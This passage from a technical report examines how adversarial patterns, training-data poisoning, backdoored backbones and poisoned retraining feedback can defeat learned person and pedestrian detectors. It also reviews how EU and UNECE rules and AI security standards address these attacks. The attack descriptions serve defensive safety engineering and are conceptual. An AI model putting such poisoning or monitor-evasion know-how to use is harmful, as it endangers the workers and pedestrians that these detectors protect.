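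The detector has little time to recover in the cell. Suppose it needs three frames at ten frames per second to confirm a person, and the robot needs another 0.4 seconds to stop. At 1.6 m/s, a walking speed that machinery designers commonly assume, the person covers 1.12 m in those 0.7 seconds. If the monitored area begins 1.5 m from the robot's reach, the robot stops while the person is still 38 cm out of reach. A pattern that hides the person for the first three frames lets them walk another 48 cm, so they come within reach before the robot stops. The long memory that helped some cars keep track of traffic signs does not help with a person the camera has never detected.

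Training data can be poisoned outside the plant. The vendor may have built the detector on a public backbone or sent images to a labelling company long before the integrator drew any zones. A backdoor introduced this way remains in the model even if the model file's signature is valid and the conduit works as designed. IEC 62443 includes requirements for the supplier's secure development process, which can cover the training pipeline if the supplier treats data and weights as part of the product.

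*Remote retraining.* The vendor may collect images from many customers, retrain the network and return a new version every month, using an authorised connection at each step. If operators mark false stops on a panel and the vendor adds those images to the training set as "no person", someone who marks real people in grey overalls as false stops can teach the detector to ignore them. A tired operator might do the same by accident. The retrained model then goes to every customer's cell, so an attacker at one plant can affect all the others. NIST gives a similar example of a plant whose attack detector learns to accept corrupted sensor values.

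Zoning does help against attacks that require access to the network. Plants also use learned anomaly detectors, which check sensor and control signals for signs of tampering. The stealthy attack that ud din and Ahmed tested inside a vehicle got past seven monitors almost unnoticed, but it required recorded traffic and the ability to alter messages. An integrator can stop outsiders from mounting this kind of attack by preventing them from recording and altering control traffic. The anomaly detector then provides a second barrier, but it doesn't justify relaxing the first.

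For the robot cell, the integrator can add measures where the zones give no protection. The plant could issue plain workwear to everyone near the cell. It could also install a new model version only after a local test shows that the version still detects people in every type of clothing used on site, with the test set stored where the vendor cannot change it. This test would reveal a failure to detect people in grey overalls, but not a failure caused by a secret trigger.

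### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is voluntary joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In the guidance, "safety" means only functional safety.

The firmest advice in the guidance is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. The second reason applies more to a chatbot that advises operators than to a person detector. CISA also describes controllers that already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state, so the guidance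 does not ban machine learning near safety equipment.

Several other recommendations apply directly to the robot cell:

- Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with set performance thresholds that trigger the change.
- Plants should push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems permanent access to the control network.
- Threat models should include adversarial inputs and data poisoning.
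- Safety and incident procedures should cover the new ways in which an AI system can fail, including how to bypass or replace it.
- Buyers should ask vendors where embedded models come from and should be able to disable AI features.

The push-based design suits the camera images, which only have to leave the safety zone. A new model has to enter the zone, so the integrator needs a separate controlled path for it. CISA's advice to limit AI control without a human in the loop is hard to apply here because nobody can approve a stop within 0.7 seconds, though a person can decide when the robot restarts.

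CISA also advises operators to refine models continuously with new plant data, to improve precision and reduce false alarms. This conflicts with functional safety practice because each new version invalidates part of the earlier test evidence. Each round of retraining also gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the data. CISA recommends testing models in simulated or non-production environments first, which reduces the conflict, but operators must still repeat the validation. For a detector with a safety role, infrequent updates with full tests are the better choice.

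### Inside the safety function or beside it

One argument for putting the learned detector inside the safety function is that conventional sensors are limited. A light curtain registers that something has crossed a line, but it cannot tell a person from a pallet or detect someone still standing behind a fixture. If it stops the robot for every pallet, staff have a reason to bypass it. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, the 2019 predecessor of IEC TS 63074, gives the example of an attack on a machine's availability that can lead to a bypassed safety function. A detector that stops the robot only for people might therefore protect them better than a simpler device that somebody has switched off.

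The draft scope of IEC 61508 sorted AI software into technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469. Developers can build and review class I software under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III. The draft applied IEC 61508 to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is itself unfinished. For class III, it allowed a SIL for the hardware that runs the software but did not extend the standard to the software. A deep network for person detection would have difficulty qualifying for class I, so a SIL claim for the whole camera function would rest on requirements that are not yet final.

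Keeping the detector outside the safety function makes sense because its dangerous failure rate under attack is unknown. Hunter's rule would then set that failure probability to 1, so a function that depends on the detector alone could not claim any SIL. Usually, a conventional device such as a safety laser scanner provides the full SIL 2, and the detector can only slow or stop the robot earlier. A deceptive vest then defeats the detector's additional protection but not the scanner's.

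This arrangement holds only as long as the detector cannot permit motion. Suppose the integrator lets the robot run at full speed whenever the camera reports an empty cell and uses the scanner only as a slower backup. If the scanner's stopping distance was calculated for reduced speed, the scanner cannot stop the robot in time when the detector misses a person. The detector is then part of the safety function again, even if the drawings label it otherwise. The integrator can check for this by assuming that the detector always reports "no person" and recalculating the scanner's stopping distance at the highest speed the robot can then reach.

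For a fenced cell, where a conventional device is sufficient, the evidence favours running the learned detector alongside the safety function rather than as part of it. This is harder to justify for a mobile robot that shares a hall with people, because a scanner that covers only one horizontal plane may miss a person leaning over a table. The designer may then have to choose between relying on a learned detector with incomplete evidence and making the robot slow and light enough not to injure anyone it hits.

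## What laws and AI security standards require

Most of the standards discussed so far are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an approval authority requires them. A manufacturer can sell a vehicle in the EU without following ISO/PAS 8800, but the vehicle needs approval under EU vehicle law. The EU AI Act names attacks on learned components, but the article that names them does not apply directly to the braking example, the landing aid or the robot cell.

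### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its technical requirements to *high-risk* AI systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the text as amended in July 2026. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs.

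Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must make the system as resilient to them as possible, for instance through redundancy or a fail-safe plan. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

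- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pretrained components;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

A printed panel at a crossing fits this list more easily than it fits aviation's "electronic interaction", because the paragraph does not require an attacker to use electronics. A dishonest annotator is a harder case, because a labelling company's staff have permission to work on the data. But they have no permission to falsify labels, and the article explicitly mentions data poisoning, so a provider would be unwise to assume that it doesn't cover dishonest annotators.

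Article 15 sets no test threshold. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. But the provider must state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to which it tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect those levels. A provider that knows that a published pattern defeats its detector would therefore have to tell the buyer, who could use this information in a safety argument.

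The Act also requires records that would support claims about training data. The technical documentation must describe, where relevant, the origin of the data, the labelling procedures and any pretrained systems. Providers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months and sign written agreements with component suppliers. The publisher of a free, open-source component does not need such an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A camera supplier that downloads an open-source image backbone may therefore get no help from the backbone's publisher.

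### Products outside Article 15

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. In the second case, the system must be a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must need third-party conformity assessment. Article 15 applies directly to products in Section A of the annex, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B includes cars, railways and, since July 2026, machinery. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to these products, and Article 15 is not one of them.

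The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change for machinery. According to its introduction, the laws in Section B will "in due course" adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. It gives no date for cars, so the manufacturer in the braking example cannot yet know what the vehicle requirements will be.

The aviation entry in Section B covers only unmanned aircraft, so it excludes the landing aid. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment also added the same paragraph to seven articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation. When the Commission adopts rules under those articles for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. This duty binds the Commission, not the company that makes the landing aid.

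The same detector can therefore fall under different laws. Suppose a city uses the pedestrian camera on a pole to hold the traffic lights at red while somebody crosses. The Act lists safety components in the management of road traffic as a high-risk use, so Article 15 would apply directly to the camera. If a passing level 4 vehicle runs the same network, vehicle law applies to it instead, although the same panel could defeat the detector in both places.

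The table compares the main laws for the three examples.

| Law | Braking example | Landing aid | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly; vehicle law is to take over similar requirements | Not directly; the Commission must consider them in aviation rules | Not directly; machinery law must reflect them by August 2028 |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Yes | No | No |
| Machinery Regulation | No | No | From 20 January 2027 |
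| Cyber Resilience Act | No | No, if certified under aviation law | Yes, for connected hardware and software |

### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties now apply to listed uses, such as the traffic-light camera, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

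If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system's type and model before the relevant date, it can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. A significant change to the design ends this exemption.

This could discourage a provider from repairing a weak detector. Suppose a company sells its first traffic-light camera in November 2027, and a year later somebody publishes a pattern that defeats it. The company can keep selling the vulnerable version, but if it retrains the network, it may have to comply in full. The amendment does not specify whether new weights alone count as a significant change to the design. A buyer who wants protection should ask for it in the contract instead of relying on the date.

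### Machinery

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI to which both this regulation and the AI Act could have applied. To avoid this overlap, the Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

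The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, so machine builders may work for about 18 months under a regulation that does not yet include them. EUROGIP warns that the effect will depend on the exact content of the Commission's acts.

During this period, the requirement on protection against corruption still applies. It is in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and it has three main parts:

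- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software.

In the robot cell, the detector's weights are safety-critical data if the stop function depends on them, so the requirement would cover an intruder who replaces the weights file. It applies less clearly to poisoned training images, because the tampering may have happened before the machine existed. A vest designed to deceive the detector corrupts neither software nor data, so the requirement does not seem to cover it.

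A separate requirement on control systems is more relevant to the vest. Where appropriate to the risks, the system must withstand external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Published clothing patterns make such an attempt foreseeable. A worker who wears the vest to save time is not acting maliciously, so that case still counts as foreseeable misuse.

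The future AI requirements may also apply to a detector outside the safety function. Under the amended AI Act, a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. If a camera slows the robot before the laser scanner stops it, the camera is intended to reduce risk, even if the integrator claims no SIL for it. It may therefore legally be a safety component, even though it is an extra measure in the functional safety documents.

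### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, meaning most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have to assess cybersecurity risks, protect the product against unauthorised access and deal with vulnerabilities after sale. The law excludes vehicles and parts covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, and products certified under aviation law, because these have their own rules. It covers the robot cell's camera and computer.

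The amended AI Act treats a high-risk system as meeting its cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if the system meets the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Union explains that this applies only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. For the traffic-light camera, a buyer would therefore learn little about a panel from a declaration based on passwords, encryption and updates. The buyer should check whether the risk assessment behind the declaration covered adversarial inputs and poisoned data.

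### Type approval under UN Regulation 155

In the braking example, the binding cybersecurity rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to hold a certificate for their cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and to get each vehicle type approved before selling it in countries that apply the rules.

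To get type approval, the manufacturer must assess the risks to the vehicle, implement proportionate measures and test whether they work. The approval authority, or a test organisation acting for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not consider every threat on the regulation's list or did too little testing. After approval, the manufacturer must report on attacks and on the effectiveness of its measures at least once a year.

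The threat list, in Annex 5, deals mainly with servers, communication channels, updates, external connections, stored data and weak cryptography. Its entries on these subjects do not name adversarial inputs, training data or learned models. Some come close:

- Entry 4.1 covers the spoofing of messages, such as false satellite positioning signals. A panel sends no message.
- Entry 12.3 covers software that somebody manipulates before an update, although the update process itself is intact. A backdoored network in a correctly signed update fits this description well.
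- Entry 16.3 covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. A LiDAR spoofer probably fits, and a panel might.
- Entry 27.1 covers hardware or software that someone has engineered to enable an attack. It could include a pretrained backbone with a backdoor.

A proposal that took effect in January 2024 improved the explanations and examples for spoofing threats. It passed with 35 votes in favour and none against (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). The example in entry 4.1 still concerns impersonated messages, not deceptive objects.

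The missing entry does not excuse the manufacturer, because it must also consider "any other relevant risk". A risk assessment for a level 4 vehicle would be hard to defend if it left out the published physical attacks on perception. GlobalAutoRegs' *Summary of Vehicle Cyber Security Workshop* (2022) reports that a UN workshop similarly concluded, about the regulation in general, that its main effect came from its requirements on threat analysis and that the list should not become a checklist.

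A manufacturer would have a weak argument that a panel lies outside the regulation. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, but the camera is such a component, and the regulation also covers the vehicle's functions.

The authority's tests focus on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high, although they are not limited to these. If a security team scores the panel as a difficult attack, the authority is therefore also less likely to test it.

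UNECE sets no numerical pass mark, such as a minimum robust accuracy, for such tests. Each authority decides which minimum performance levels to apply and shares its methods and criteria with the other authorities through a common database. They then have 14 days to comment. This process could produce a shared test for adversarial panels, but until it does, a manufacturer might face different expectations in different countries.

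### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156, the companion rule on software updates, requires the manufacturer to run a certified software update management system, protect updates against tampering and determine whether each update affects functions that an authority has approved. The regulation has no threat list and does not mention attacks on learned perception.

The regulation still applies when the supplier retrains the pedestrian detector, because its definition of software includes digital data, and the weights are data. If the new weights change how the vehicle brakes, the manufacturer may need an extension of its approval before it can distribute them. Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can then ask for another test report. These steps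 delay the new weights, so a panel stays effective for longer. The manufacturer can prepare by agreeing with the authority in advance on the tests it will repeat after retraining.

### Security standards for AI

Three new documents on AI security could help a company meet these laws. All three are voluntary.

ETSI published the European Standard EN 304 223 on 15 January 2026. According to IDM's trade-press report *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), the standard sets out 13 principles and requirements over five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. It covers systems that contain deep neural networks and addresses threats including data poisoning. The report describes the requirements as a baseline and mentions no test thresholds.

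ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO and IEC planned to publish in October 2026, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. As guidance, it contains no requirements, but other standards can use its definitions. For example, the draft European standard prEN 18282 bases its definitions of data poisoning and model theft on the draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

The European draft, *prEN 18282*, is the document most closely tied to Article 15. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comments on 7 May 2026 and plan to publish it in January 2027. It covers the five kinds of attack in Article 15 and groups the measures under the article's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". Its chapter on testing includes poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team tests and acceptance criteria.

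According to its scope, prEN 18282 will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. A single numerical threshold would be difficult to justify because the standard applies to all high-risk AI, including systems that assess job applicants and systems that control traffic. The provider will probably have to derive a threshold from its own risk assessment, as the manufacturer did for the 99% requirement in the braking example.

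The draft's definitions could also weaken a test. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which, like EASA's description of evasion, does not describe a panel well. A provider that tested only small pixel changes might claim to have covered adversarial examples while leaving out the attack most likely to occur on the road. The draft's definition of model evasion is wider, covering any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

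| Document | Status in October 2026 | Type of content | Test threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published in January 2026 | Baseline requirements | None mentioned by IDM |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Due for publication this month | Guidance | None, because it contains no requirements |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 | Requirements, measures and tests | A clause on acceptance criteria; a common figure is unlikely |

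### Legal presumption and safety evidence

In the EU, once the Official Journal lists a standard as *harmonised* for a law, authorities must presume that a product conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The final version of prEN 18282 could gain this status for Article 15, but the draft does not have it.

Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will also have a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation, which could help the builder of the robot cell. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the Omnibus became law, advised manufacturers without harmonised standards to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, to consider the state of science and technology.

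A functional safety assessor checking a product against ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 has to decide whether the evidence supports each claim in the safety case, and a legal presumption does not settle that question. The presumption also does not establish a SIL or ASIL, because none of the three AI security standards provides a dangerous failure rate or a substitute for one.

Conformity is more useful as evidence about processes. In the braking example, an audit against ETSI EN 304 223 could support the claim that the supplier controlled access to its training images, but it would not show that the detector finds a pedestrian beside a panel. For that, the assessor would need the test report, including the panel sizes, the attacker's knowledge, the number of approaches and the misses. Tests under prEN 18282 could supply this information if the provider tested against the safety requirement's threat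 model.

The assessor should also read the provider's justifications for anything it left out. The draft allows alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider explains the choice in its technical documentation. Two products could therefore conform to the same standard but differ greatly in how well they are protected against a panel.

Approval authorities have more freedom to decide what they accept. Under Regulation 155, an authority can consider reports based on these standards as part of the manufacturer's documents, but it still has to see the vehicle tested. UNECE expects the authority's staff to know automotive risk assessment, citing ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples. The same people should therefore be able to examine both the safety and security arguments. In aviation, an applicant would have to agree with EASA on how such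 a standard meets the security objectives for machine learning, and conforming to it would not replace organisations' duties under Part-IS.

The manufacturer can plan one set of attack tests for the approval authority and the safety assessor instead of repeating the work for each. Both can use the results, even though they apply different criteria, if the tests follow the robustness requirement and record every miss.
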